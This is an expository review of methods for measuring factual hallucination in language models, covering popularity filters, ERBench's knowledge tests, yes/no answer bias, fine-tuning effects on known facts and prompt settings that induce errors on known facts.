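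The prompt may also account for part of the rise in recall. Giordano and Razniewski told models that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10, which could lead models to list fewer facts for an obscure name. They tested other ranges but did not split the results by popularity. When they cut the suggested numbers to between 5 and 10 for popular subjects and 1 for the rest, GPT-5.4's overall recall fell from 25.9% to 20.7%. Even the least popular group is not very obscure, as every entity had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters or more.

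An empty list may not mean that a model knows nothing about a subject, so using it as a knowledge test requires care. In the same study, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski think it was deliberately abstaining, possibly because of safety training. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at its low reasoning setting and only 15 at its high one. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% at the high setting while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%, so the extra statements included both real knowledge and less reliable material.

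A full list of facts doesn't prove that a model knows an entity either. Given 100 invented names, such as "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Yet Llama 4 Scout had by far the lowest recall on real entities.

### A peak in the middle

So far rarity has pushed errors steadily up, steadily down or hardly at all. Bang and colleagues found a different shape. They had language models invent businesses and events in real cities and countries, for example a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and searched the web to confirm that none existed. They then grouped the places by how often their names occur in a large collection of digitised books. Models most often treated an invented item as real when the place was in the middle group. (One sentence in the paper has "lowest" instead of "highest", but the appendix and the explanation both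 fit "highest".)

The proposed explanation is that the middle group lies near the boundary of what a model knows. If a town's name rarely appeared in its training data, the model can detect that it lacks information and declines to answer. If it knows a city very well, it can tell that the business isn't there. In between, it knows enough to produce a plausible answer but not enough to detect that the business is invented. The part about well-known cities is less convincing, since no model could know every bookstore in Paris. The test also varies only how familiar the place is, because the invented item is absent from the training data in every group.

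Head-to-Tail's film questions, which concern real people and titles, show a similar peak. ChatGPT's hallucination rate was 11.5% in the head, 16.6% in the torso and 11.8% in the tail. With about 1,000 questions in each group, a 5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Between head and torso, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 46.4% while abstention stayed at 37%, so all the lost accuracy became errors. Between torso and tail, accuracy fell to 6.4%, but abstention rose even more, to 82%, so the hallucination rate dropped. A study that compared only the most and least popular films would have found almost no difference in hallucination rate.

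### Popularity as a stand-in for knowledge

Since models know more about popular entities, an evaluator could assume that they know the popular ones instead of testing them. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) make this assumption in one experiment in *RAGognizer*. They built a detector that flags hallucinations by reading a model's internal activity while the model writes. They trained the detector on facts whose Wikipedia sources date from after 23 May 2024, too late for any of the four models that answered the questions to have learned them. They then tested it on questions from PopQA, assuming that models know what the most popular Wikipedia articles contain.

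The assumption about popularity is less safe than the one about dates, because a fact's date can show that a model never saw it in training, but its popularity can't show that the model learned it. This makes the results from Ridder and colleagues harder to interpret. They report the chance that the detector scores a hallucinated answer above a sound one, where 50% is guessing. That chance was 96.1% when the prompt included a text that agreed with the model's presumed knowledge, 93.8% when the text contradicted it, and only 69.3% when there was no text. They conclude that what the detector learned from questions with a text carries over only partly to questions without one. But the detector read the internal activity of a small model with 4 billion parameters, which may not have known many of the answers. If so, its internal activity would differ less between true and false answers. A knowledge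 test on each question would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

Head-to-Tail illustrates how poorly a popularity filter can identify what a model knows. If an evaluator had treated its head questions as "known" to GPT-4 and dropped the rest, the filter would have kept questions that GPT-4 answered correctly only 40% of the time and discarded 57% of all the questions GPT-4 got right. Keeping only the top tenth of the head would hardly have helped, since GPT-4 was right on 46% of those questions, wrong on 21% and unsure about the rest. Newer models know more, so the filter should work better for them, but an evaluator could only find out how much better by testing what they know.

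A popularity filter also gives every model the same list of questions. On the head questions, GPT-4 answered 40% correctly, ChatGPT 29% and Llama 2 16%. These models plainly did not know the same things, and a list based on votes or page views cannot reflect that. Such a list is neither an own known set nor a commonly known set, since no model has passed a test on any of its questions.

Bang and colleagues use popularity more cautiously. For questions that need a long answer, they leave out the five least central of ten levels of Wikipedia pages because models would otherwise abstain too often to be scored. For short questions they keep all ten and call every abstention a "false refusal", however obscure the page. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 83% of the short questions, and it may well not have known some of the answers.

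The evidence linking popularity to errors is also mostly correlational. The causal evidence from Kandpal and colleagues is about the number of training documents relevant to a question, which votes and page views track only roughly. Popular and obscure entities differ in other ways too. Obscure works, for example, are more likely to share a title with a famous one, which can mislead a model even if its training data covered both. GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk as the author of the 1996 novel *Choke*, which Stuart Woods wrote. Palahniuk wrote a much better-known novel with the same title.

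The kind of question can matter more than popularity. GPT-4 did slightly better on torso books (24.3%) than on head books (22.8%), and its accuracy on tail books was 16.9%. When Sun and colleagues kept only the kinds of questions that people are more likely to ask, its accuracy on books overall rose from 21.3% to 39.1%. That increase is more than twice the largest gap between popularity groups. The groups are based on how popular each book is, and even a very famous book has facts that hardly anyone has written down.

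Even a perfect count of training documents would only show how likely a model is to have learned a fact, not whether a particular model did or can produce the fact when asked. Calderon and colleagues found that models often store rare facts that they fail to recall. GPT-4 could therefore have answered wrongly about *Choke* because it didn't know the fact or despite knowing it, and the book's popularity score would be the same in both cases.

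## One benchmark scored on three sets of questions

A popularity score selects the same famous facts for every model, whatever each one has learned. *ERBench*, which Oh and colleagues built at the South Korean university KAIST and at Microsoft, instead asks each model whether it knows each of 7,485 films, footballers, airports, songs and books. It also asks test questions about each item. Oh and colleagues publish each model's hallucination rate over all questions, over its own known set and over the commonly known set.

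The models date from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini-Pro from Google, Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 2 70B from Meta and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Their scores are of little use for choosing a model today, but the effects of the filter are still worth studying because they depend mostly on how the test works.

### From a film table to a question

ERBench generates its questions from ordinary tables of data, using a property called a functional dependency. One group of columns determines another if any two rows that match in the first group also match in the second. In a table of films, for example, title and year determine the director and running time, so *Star Wars* from 1977 can have only one director, George Lucas, and one length, 121 minutes.

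The yes/no questions about films use the dependency

release year, star, director → title.

The row for *Avatar* has 2009, CCH Pounder and James Cameron on the left. The basic question asks whether there is a 2009 film starring Pounder and directed by Cameron. The right answer to a basic question is always "Yes". The negated question asks whether it is true that there are no such films, and the right answer is always "No". A multiple-choice question uses a different dependency, in which title and year determine director, country and genre. It names *Avatar*, makes one statement about each of the three, and asks which statement is false. In Oh and colleagues' example, the false statement is that *Avatar* is an animation.

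The yes/no questions never mention the film's title. The prompt tells the model to answer yes or no and then explain why, or to say "unsure", and ERBench searches the explanation for the word "Avatar". Oh and colleagues negate the question instead of naming the wrong director because, if no film fits the description, there is no title to search for.

The search is reliable only if the dependency holds. Year, star and director don't always identify a single film. For example, Francis Ford Coppola directed John Cazale in both *The Conversation* and *The Godfather Part II* in 1974. Oh and colleagues leave the database's owner to decide which dependencies hold. They also read 500 explanations from each model themselves and agreed with the automatic search on 93% to 97% of them. Most of the search's mistakes were on self-contradictory explanations.

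ERBench reports accuracy (A) and hallucination rate (H) as defined earlier, and adds rationale accuracy (R), the share of explanations that contain the required keyword. The explanation doesn't affect H. Given the coordinates of Catsa Airport in Costa Rica, GPT-4 correctly replied that there was an airport there but called it Nosara Airport, which doesn't count towards H. GPT-3.5 wrongly agreed that no film from 1997 starred Leonardo DiCaprio and was directed by James Cameron. That answer counts towards H, even though the explanation went on to name *Titanic*.

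### Asking a model what it knows

For the yes/no questions, the knowledge test is a single prompt that chains several questions together: whether the model knows the film with a given title and year, if so whether a given person directed it, and if so whether it has a given length. A second instruction reads "Answer the following question in yes or no. Be concise". The model counts as knowing the film only if every reply is "Yes". For the multiple-choice questions, Oh and colleagues split the chain into separate prompts because they noticed that models tend to answer "No" automatically when one prompt lists many attributes.

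The prompt supplies the true director and the true length, so the model only has to confirm facts, not produce them. The right answer is always "Yes", so a program that printed "Yes" every time would pass all 7,485 items. The test includes no wrong directors or invented films to catch a model that agrees with everything. Invented names like Giordano and Razniewski's would have served that purpose.

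The number of items each model passed on in the yes/no version varied widely:

| Model | Films | Footballers | Airports | Songs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,352 | 1,007 | 1,293 | 1,068 | 1,211 |
| GPT-4 | 1,266 | 1,280 | 636 | 625 | 636 |
| Gemini-Pro | 1,020 | 859 | 1,208 | 1,359 | 1,485 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 656 | 653 | 574 | 145 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 426 | 459 | 1,496 | 1,186 | 855 |
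| Llama 2 70B | 390 | 128 | 1,011 | 238 | 650 |
| Commonly known set | 191 | 67 | 309 | 54 | 34 |
| All items | 1,485 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

These numbers depend heavily on the prompt. Mistral passed on 426 films in the yes/no version and 1,284 in the multiple-choice version, which asks about different attributes, each in a separate question. Llama 2's results varied more. Of 1,500 footballers, it passed on 128 when the dependency started from nationality, club and shirt number, one in the multiple-choice version, and 1,164 in a version for multi-step questions, which start from the player's name. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a model can know who Lionel Messi is without knowing his shirt number. But it means the test doesn't identify a fixed set of footballers that Llama 2 knows.

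The multiple-choice version also produced very small common sets of 20 books, 19 airports and 16 songs. Oh and colleagues don't report a model's score on its own known set if that set has fewer than 20 items, because they consider the result meaningless, and they leave the model out when they form the common set. For books, this excluded Claude, which had eight known items, and Llama 2, which had none and would have left the common set empty. Yet they report scores on the common sets of 19 airports and 16 songs. With 16 songs, one answer changes the rate by about six points.

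### Film and football scores on the three sets

The yes/no questions have larger common sets. These are the hallucination rates on the basic questions, as percentages:

| Model | Films: all | Films: own known | Films: common | Football: all | Football: own known | Football: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 15 | 3 | 62 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 35 | 8 | 38 | 38 | 27 |
| Gemini-Pro | 43 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 22 |
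| Mistral 7B | 71 | 52 | 39 | 50 | 46 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 44 | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 98 | 95 | 90 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

On films, every model's rate falls from the first column to the second and again to the third. The models rank in the same order in all three columns, although reversals are possible in theory.

The weighted-average formula gives each model's error rate on the films for which it did not pass the knowledge test. GPT-4's error rate was about 35% on films for which it passed and roughly 82% on the others. Mistral's rates were 52% and 79%. A bare "Yes" to the knowledge test therefore helped predict these two models' accuracy on films. It was less predictive for Gemini, whose rates were 40% and about 50%.

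The gaps between models change a good deal with the set of questions. GPT-4 and Gemini are one point apart over all films but 22 points apart on the 191 commonly known films, where GPT-4 made about 15 errors and Gemini about 57. That difference is far too large to be chance.

Abstention accounts for most of this change:

| Films | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: abstained | Gemini: right | Gemini: wrong | Gemini: abstained |
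|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 42% | 0% | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Own known set | 65% | 35% | 0% | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Commonly known set | 92% | 8% | 0% | 63% | 30% | 7% |

GPT-4 almost never abstained on films, so each point it gained in accuracy lowered its hallucination rate by about a point. Gemini gained more accuracy, 42 points against 34, but 29 of those points came from abstaining less often, so its hallucination rate fell by only 13 points. If we divide wrong answers by attempted answers instead, Gemini's rates are 67%, 59% and 32%, which are 24 or 25 points higher than GPT-4's on all three sets. GPT-4 was therefore already much more accurate when it answered on the full list, but the two hallucination rates were level there because Gemini abstained on many difficult films.

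The football rates change little except for GPT-4's, which falls by 11 points between the full list of players and the common set. No other model's rate changes by more than four points between those sets, and four of the six models have a higher rate on at least one filtered set than on the full list. With only 67 players in the common set, differences of a few points are not meaningful.

The filter did affect the football results. Claude's accuracy nearly tripled, from 16% on all players to 45% on the common ones. But its abstentions fell by slightly more, from 60% to 28%, so its hallucination rate rose from 24% to 27%. Gemini was right about fewer than 1% of players, but it has the lowest hallucination rate on football because it abstained on about four in five.

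On the common set of football questions, GPT-4 named the right player in 96% of its explanations but gave the wrong yes/no answer 27% of the time. So in at least 23% of its replies, it named the right player and still answered wrongly. The wording of the questions may explain some of these errors, because a model that knows a player well can find more details to dispute. The data come from the video game FIFA 20, and the questions ask about club and shirt number "in 2019". Eden Hazard moved from Chelsea to Real Madrid that summer, so he had two clubs that year, but the table lists only one.

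### Did the filter remove obscure films?

Oh and colleagues found that most models do better on the common set, and say this is likely because it excludes long-tail entities. They didn't measure how well known the films were. They could have tested their explanation directly with IMDb vote counts, which Sun and colleagues used for *Head-to-Tail*.

The published scores offer some indirect support. GPT-3.5 passed the knowledge test on 91% of all the films, and its hallucination rate on those 1,352 films was 15%. On the 191 common films, which are a subset of them, its rate was 3%. Judged by GPT-3.5's own replies, all 1,352 are equally "known", and the 191 differ only in that five other models also said "Yes" to them. Fame is the obvious explanation, because it would lead six models from five companies to agree on a film and would also make the film easier for each of them.

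The explanations show the same pattern. GPT-4 named the right film in 76% of its explanations over all films, 81% on its own known set and 96% on the common set. For Mistral, the shares were 28%, 54% and 59%. A model can't raise this share by saying "Yes" more often, because the question doesn't contain the title.

More recent evidence also suggests that a model's report about what it knows partly measures fame. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better and ranked the names from their replies. Each model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel of models knew the names. Its correlation with the model's own record, on names it demonstrably knew, was about zero. If ERBench's models behaved similarly, the knowledge test would partly select for popularity, as a count of votes or page views would. That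 would make Oh and colleagues' explanation more plausible and the test less specific to each model than it seems.

Other explanations are possible. The common films might be more recent or more often American, which one could check using the year and country columns in the ERBench table. If dropping obscure items explained the fall in hallucination rates, football rates should also have fallen, but they didn't. All six models did name the right footballer more often on the common set than over all players. So fame may well explain why models recall more of what is left after filtering, even where the hallucination rate doesn't fall.

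### A habit of answering "Yes" or "No"

The knowledge test keeps the items for which a model answers "Yes", and the right answer to the basic question about each of those items is also "Yes". A film can therefore pass the test, and the model can then get the basic question right, because something about the film makes the model likely to say "Yes", even if the model recalls nothing about it.

This matters because models do have such habits. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. In English, the models chose the negative option 31% to 203% more often when asked for "Yes" or "No" than in a neutral wording that offered two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Braun also asked models whether they disagreed with a statement, so that "No" meant agreement. Four of the five said "No" more often than they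 had chosen the negative option in the neutral wording, and Braun concludes that the models favor the word "No" itself, not disagreement. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because "No" now stood for the positive option, and all five models said it less often than they had chosen that option in the neutral wording. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, linked the habit to knowledge. They first sorted questions by whether a model knew the right answer, held a wrong one, or had no relevant knowledge. They then asked each question in a yes/no form and in a form where the model picks one of two full statements. For each form they calculated

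Δ = accuracy when the right answer is negative − accuracy when it is positive,

and defined the bias as half of Δ for the yes/no form minus Δ for the other. A model that always says "No" has a Δ of 1 in the yes/no form. If it favours neither kind of statement in the other form, its bias is 0.5. With four models and seven question sets there were 28 cases, and when the models lacked the relevant knowledge the bias was positive in 24 of them. It was weaker when they had an answer in mind, right or wrong.

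For ERBench, this means that a model that doesn't know a film will tend to answer "No" to both the knowledge test and the basic question. The first answer correctly marks the film as unknown, while the second counts as a hallucination. Leaving out those films lowers H partly by removing wrong guesses of "No", so the test and the score are less independent than they look.

The negated questions test whether the filter merely selects films for which a model tends to answer "Yes", since "Yes" is the wrong answer to these questions. If it did, the error rate on them should rise after filtering. GPT-4's error rate instead fell from 53% over all films to 47% on its own known set and 10% on the common set. Together with the rise in correctly named films, this rules out that explanation.

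Testing a model only on facts it knows doesn't stop a habit of answering "Yes" or "No" from distorting its basic scores, though. GPT-3.5 has the best film scores in the table, well ahead of its successor GPT-4. On its own known set, it answered "Yes" to 85% of the basic questions, which was correct, and to 94% of the negated ones, which was wrong. So for at least 79% of those films, it answered "Yes" both when asked whether there was such a film and when asked whether there were no such films. Llama 2 answered "No" to almost every question about films, which gave it a hallucination rate of 95% on the basic questions and 0% on the negated ones.

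When Oh and colleagues put eight sample questions and answers before each film question, balanced between "Yes" and "No", Llama 2's basic rate on its own known set fell from 95% to 33%, and its negated rate rose from 0% to 26%. GPT-3.5's negated rate fell from 94% to 30%. Since the films and models were the same, most of Llama 2's apparent hallucinations about films it "knew" came from a habit in how it answered yes-or-no questions, which the examples largely removed.

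Averaging the two wordings cancels much of the habit, since a model that always prints the same word scores exactly 50%:

| Model | All films | Own known set | Commonly known set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 26% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 47.5% | 41% | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49% | 47.5% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.5% | 70% | 65% |

Claude is missing because its published accuracy and hallucination rate for negated questions on the common set add up to more than 100%. The models' order now depends on the set. Mistral has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4 over all films and when each is scored on its own known set, but GPT-4's rate is less than half of Mistral's on the films on which all six models passed. GPT-3.5 drops from first place to near the bottom. The stable order in the basic scores partly reflected how readily each model says "Yes".

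On films, Claude answered 70% of the basic questions in its own known set wrongly, but it named the right film in 87% of its explanations. In 58% of its replies, it got the yes/no answer wrong and then gave the correct title. The prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, so the model may have answered "No" before it produced the title. The wording of the questions may also have led it to answer "No", since CCH Pounder, for instance, has only a supporting role in *Avatar*. On multiple-choice questions about films it passed on, its hallucination rate was 1%. The 70% error rate is therefore not good evidence that Claude often misstates facts about films it knows.

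The multi-step questions produced a similar case. When asked whether the director of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film was born in the 1960s, Gemini correctly named Rob Marshall but said there was no public information about his date of birth. When asked separately for Marshall's year of birth, it said 1960. H does not count this failure because Gemini abstained the first time.

### Airports that Mistral "knows"

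The airport questions provide the clearest evidence against the knowledge test. Mistral passed the test for 1,496 of 1,500 airports. The basic question is whether there is an airport at a given latitude and longitude. Mistral answered correctly 71% of the time, but the share of its explanations that named the right airport rounds to zero.

Even a model that has read about an airport might fail to name it from its coordinates. The multiple-choice questions are fairer because they give the airport's name and ask which of four statements about it is false. Mistral passed the corresponding knowledge test on 1,390 airports but picked the false statement for 13% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 passed on only 91 airports and picked the false statement for 96% of them.

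With songs, the small model again has the bigger known set. Mistral passed the filter on 1,186 songs and GPT-4 on 625, but Mistral named the right artist for only 3% of its set (about 36 songs), compared with 74% for GPT-4 (about 460). Scoring each model on its own known set would therefore test GPT-4 mostly on songs it can attribute and Mistral mostly on songs it can't. In this case the filter makes the comparison worse than using no filter, because it counts Mistral's lack of knowledge as a failure to use what it knows.

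How readily a model claims knowledge seems to depend on who made it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,503 English definitions and asked for the word each one defined. A model could also reply that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it. One of Google's Gemma models gave that reply 4 times, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave it 1,468 times. The models differed much less in a separate test, which counted the words that each model repeatedly failed to produce but could pick out of four options. Those counts ranged from 132 to 521. Among the words that models failed to produce, they claimed to know the ones they couldn't recognise about as often as the ones they could. The experiment tested vocabulary, not facts about the world, but the wide spread in claims resembles the one in ERBench.

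Models also deny knowledge that they have. GPT-4 failed the multiple-choice knowledge test on 1,409 airports, but its published scores imply that it still answered about 75% of the questions about those airports correctly, three times the rate of random guessing. Some of those answers may come from reasoning, since an airport's name can reveal its country. Even so, the filter discards 1,409 of 1,500 airports although the model can answer most of the questions about them, which wastes a lot of usable material.

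Newer models have the same weakness. People who test a trading strategy on past data need facts that the model doesn't already know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests one way to find them, which is to keep only the facts that a model says it doesn't know. For GPT-5, this filter kept 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covers, but GPT-5 answered 75% of those correctly. On facts from after that period it got 33%, close to the 27% expected from chance. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the same pattern less strongly. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy differed by only a few points between the two periods.

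Offering "I don't know" as a third option in the knowledge test would help a little. Song and colleagues found that the option generally reduces the bias towards "No", but it removes fewer of the false "Yes" claims that put unknown items into the known set. On questions where the right answer was "Yes" but GPT-4o lacked the knowledge, it switched to abstaining for 62% of its "No" answers and only 34% of its "Yes" answers when given the option.

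A better safeguard is to check the model's claims of knowledge against its answers. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks a model a question, and asks in a separate conversation whether it can answer that question correctly, so that the answer doesn't influence the self-assessment. The self-assessment counts as accurate if the model says "Yes" and answers correctly, or says "No" and answers incorrectly. Each question is repeated five times. ERBench could have used its own explanations similarly, counting a film as known only if the model can name it from the year, star and director. An evaluator can also skip the self-report and test the model's answers repeatedly, as Simhi and colleagues do.

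### Fine-tuning changes the exam

Developers often want to know whether further training has made a model more reliable. Oh and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on data about 3,000 footballers and, in a second experiment, on a mixture of data about films, footballers, songs and books. They reran the knowledge test on each version, so each has its own known set.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Films passed on | H, basic questions | H, negated questions |
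|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,352 | 15% | 94% |
| Trained on footballers | 1,006 | 12% | 11% |
| Trained on four subjects | 438 | 5% | 65% |

The fall from 15% to 5% on the basic questions may not be an improvement, because the last row covers fewer than a third as many films as the first. The original model's rate was already 3% on the 191 commonly known films. It might also have been 5% or lower on the 438 films in the last row, in which case the training brought no improvement on the basic questions.

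We can draw a firmer conclusion from the negated questions. The original model got only about 6% of them right over all 1,485 films, or roughly 90 films, so it must have been wrong on at least 90% of any 1,006 of those films. The version trained on footballers was wrong on 11%. The choice of films can't explain that difference, so the training did change how the model handles negated questions.

Surprisingly, after training on films, songs and books, the model passed the knowledge test on far fewer of each. The known films fell from 1,352 to 438, the songs from 1,068 to 137 and the books from 1,211 to 109. The training probably changed when the model says "Yes", rather than erasing most of what it knew about these subjects. That would fit its answers about songs, which were mostly "No", since it was right on 91% of the negated questions but only 20% of the basic ones. Scoring all three versions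 on the same films, such as those every version passes on, would have avoided the problem. So would reporting the rates over all films, as Oh and colleagues do for the six original models.

### A successor without the filter

Four of ERBench's seven authors later built TDBench, a benchmark for facts that change over time. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models up to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. Their main experiments include no knowledge test, so they don't repeat the comparison of three question sets with newer models.

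TDBench does address two other weaknesses. Each row of its tables has a start and an end date, and the dependency only has to hold at any one time. For example, a country and an office determine one person at a time. Such a table could list both of Hazard's clubs. TDBench also includes questions whose right answer is that nobody fits, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. Even with the relevant database rows in the prompt, GPT-4o got only 62% of these questions right, and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, got 8%.

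It also grades the explanation. A model that correctly names the current monarch of Sweden must also give the correct date the reign began. On questions about current facts drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o scored 74% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 65% when only the answer was graded. When the date also had to be right, GPT-4o fell to 49% and Llama to 57%.

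## Experiments that make models err on facts they know

ERBench accepted a model's bare "Yes" as evidence that it knew a film or an airport. Stricter experiments count a fact as known only after the model has given the right answer several times. The researchers then change something, usually the prompt, and count how many of the known facts the model now gets wrong.

### Four levels of knowledge

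Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions generated from Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen sample questions of the same type and their answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model takes the most probable word at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which the software adds some randomness. These 170 answers place each fact at one of four levels:

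| Level | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | Capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | Scott McGrew's occupation (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Location of Benedict (Hubbard County) | 36% |

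There is no list of the facts PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels indirectly, by training the model further on other questions and testing it again. It got at most 3.2% of the Unknown facts right, so few of them were known facts that the first test had missed. When they used fewer than ten prompts to label the facts, the model later got more of the supposedly unknown ones right. They also tried asking the model whether the correct answer was true, and labelling the fact unknown if the model gave that a low probability. When this method labelled the same number of facts unknown, the model later answered far more of them correctly. In this preliminary comparison, making the model produce the answer was the better test of what it didn't know.

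### Training that damages known facts

The same experiments made the model err on facts it had known. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), using facts from a single level each time. None of the test questions appeared in that training. The table gives the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts when it did best on a separate set of questions (after 5 to 10 passes through the training examples) and after 50 passes.

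| Level of the training facts | Best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts made the model fail on 44% of the facts it had known best. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. This behavior spread to other kinds of question, so that training on where places are, for example, could damage answers about who founded a company.

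Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, as does removing the unknown facts. A third remedy is to replace their answers with "I don't know". After 50 passes over a training set that was half unknown facts, a model answered every test question and got 61% wrong. With the replacement, it answered 56% of the questions, and its hallucination rate H fell to about 21%. The share of all test questions it answered correctly also fell, from 39% to about 34%.

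*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the four levels to another training experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 points, to roughly 80%, and lowered it considerably more on MaybeKnown facts, so the level assigned to a fact before training helped predict whether the model would get it wrong afterward.

### Asking again with a different prompt

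Simhi and colleagues introduced WACK, a method for finding "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". Unlike training, which changes the model itself, WACK changes only the text before the question. The first of its two steps is the six-answer knowledge test described earlier, a cut-down version of Gekhman and colleagues' procedure. Simhi and colleagues drop the facts that a model gets right in some rounds but not all.

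In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found only 3% to 5% of questions in this middle range, whereas Gekhman and colleagues placed 40% of their facts in the two middle levels. The two studies used different models and questions, but they also tested knowledge differently. WACK takes all six answers from the same kind of prompt, with three sample questions, while the four-level scheme uses ten different sets of sample questions. A fact that the model recalls after some sets and not others is MaybeKnown in the four-level scheme, but in WACK the model can easily get it right all six times or wrong all six times.

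The second step asks the known questions again in four settings:

- **Truthful**: an instruction to be accurate, in one of ten wordings, such as the one that led Llama to answer "Arctic fox".
- **Persona**: a request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender.
- **Alice-Bob**: a story, with typing errors, in which Bob is the weaker of two students and needs only half marks on a hard test.
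- **Snowballing**: three sample questions with wrong answers, for instance that the capital of France is Berlin.

The first three settings also include one correctly answered sample question. The models were Gemma-2-9B from Google, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B. The figures are errors as a percentage of each model's own known set:

| Model and questions | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
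|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 21.8 |

The error rates range from 4% to 24%. The highest rates come from Snowballing, where it isn't clear that the wrong answers count as errors, because the models may have been following a pattern rather than failing to recall the facts. Base models continue text, and the most likely continuation of a quiz full of wrong answers may well be another wrong answer. After such quizzes, Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of united Germany, and Mistral said that the stars on the US flag are red.

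The choice of setting also changes which model looks best, which a single figure for "errors despite knowledge" would not show. On Natural Questions, Gemma has the lowest error rate of the three models in the three milder settings and the highest in Snowballing, and Llama's ranking is the reverse. The models passed the knowledge test on similar numbers of questions, so differences in the size of their known sets can't explain the reversal.

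The milder settings are better evidence about everyday use. *HACK* drops Snowballing and adds more ordinary wordings, such as "Please help me with the next questions!" With these wordings, models erred on 3.7% to 5.2% of known TriviaQA questions and 7.1% to 10.6% of known Natural Questions, slightly less than in the Truthful setting or about the same. So the request for accuracy probably did little harm in itself. The altered prompts also contain one sample question instead of the knowledge test's three, which may have caused some of the errors.

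These percentages exclude questions the models didn't know the answers to, which accounted for far more of these small models' errors. In the Truthful setting, Llama made 842 errors on TriviaQA questions it knew, but it had failed another 7,356 questions six times. If it got all of those wrong again, about 10% of its errors were on questions it knew. On Natural Questions, the share was about 5% because Llama knew far fewer of the answers, even though its error rate on known questions was twice as high.

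### Correcting the errors

If errors made despite knowledge and errors from ignorance have different causes, a remedy that adds no information should help only with the first kind. Simhi and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with another instruction, which asked for factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". They tried it on 500 errors of each kind for each combination of model, question set and setting. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance.

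The gap is large and appears in every comparison, but the way the questions were selected could produce much of it. The model had already answered each question in the first group correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, so a third prompt has a fair chance of eliciting the right answer. A question entered the second group only after six failures. In the Truthful setting, the errors occurred after an instruction to be accurate, yet adding a second, very similar instruction corrected 17% to 34% of them. It's hard to see what the second instruction would add, which suggests that the selection matters. Replacing it with a neutral sentence would show how much of the improvement any change of wording can produce.

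The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the instruction. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a paraphrase and got the same overall pattern. But for Mistral in the Snowballing setting, the share of errors corrected dropped from 49% to 18% on TriviaQA and from 51% to 16% on Natural Questions.

Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The reduction methods worked far better on errors that some rewording could fix than on errors that no rewording fixed. The selection problem applies here too, at least to methods that work by changing the prompt.

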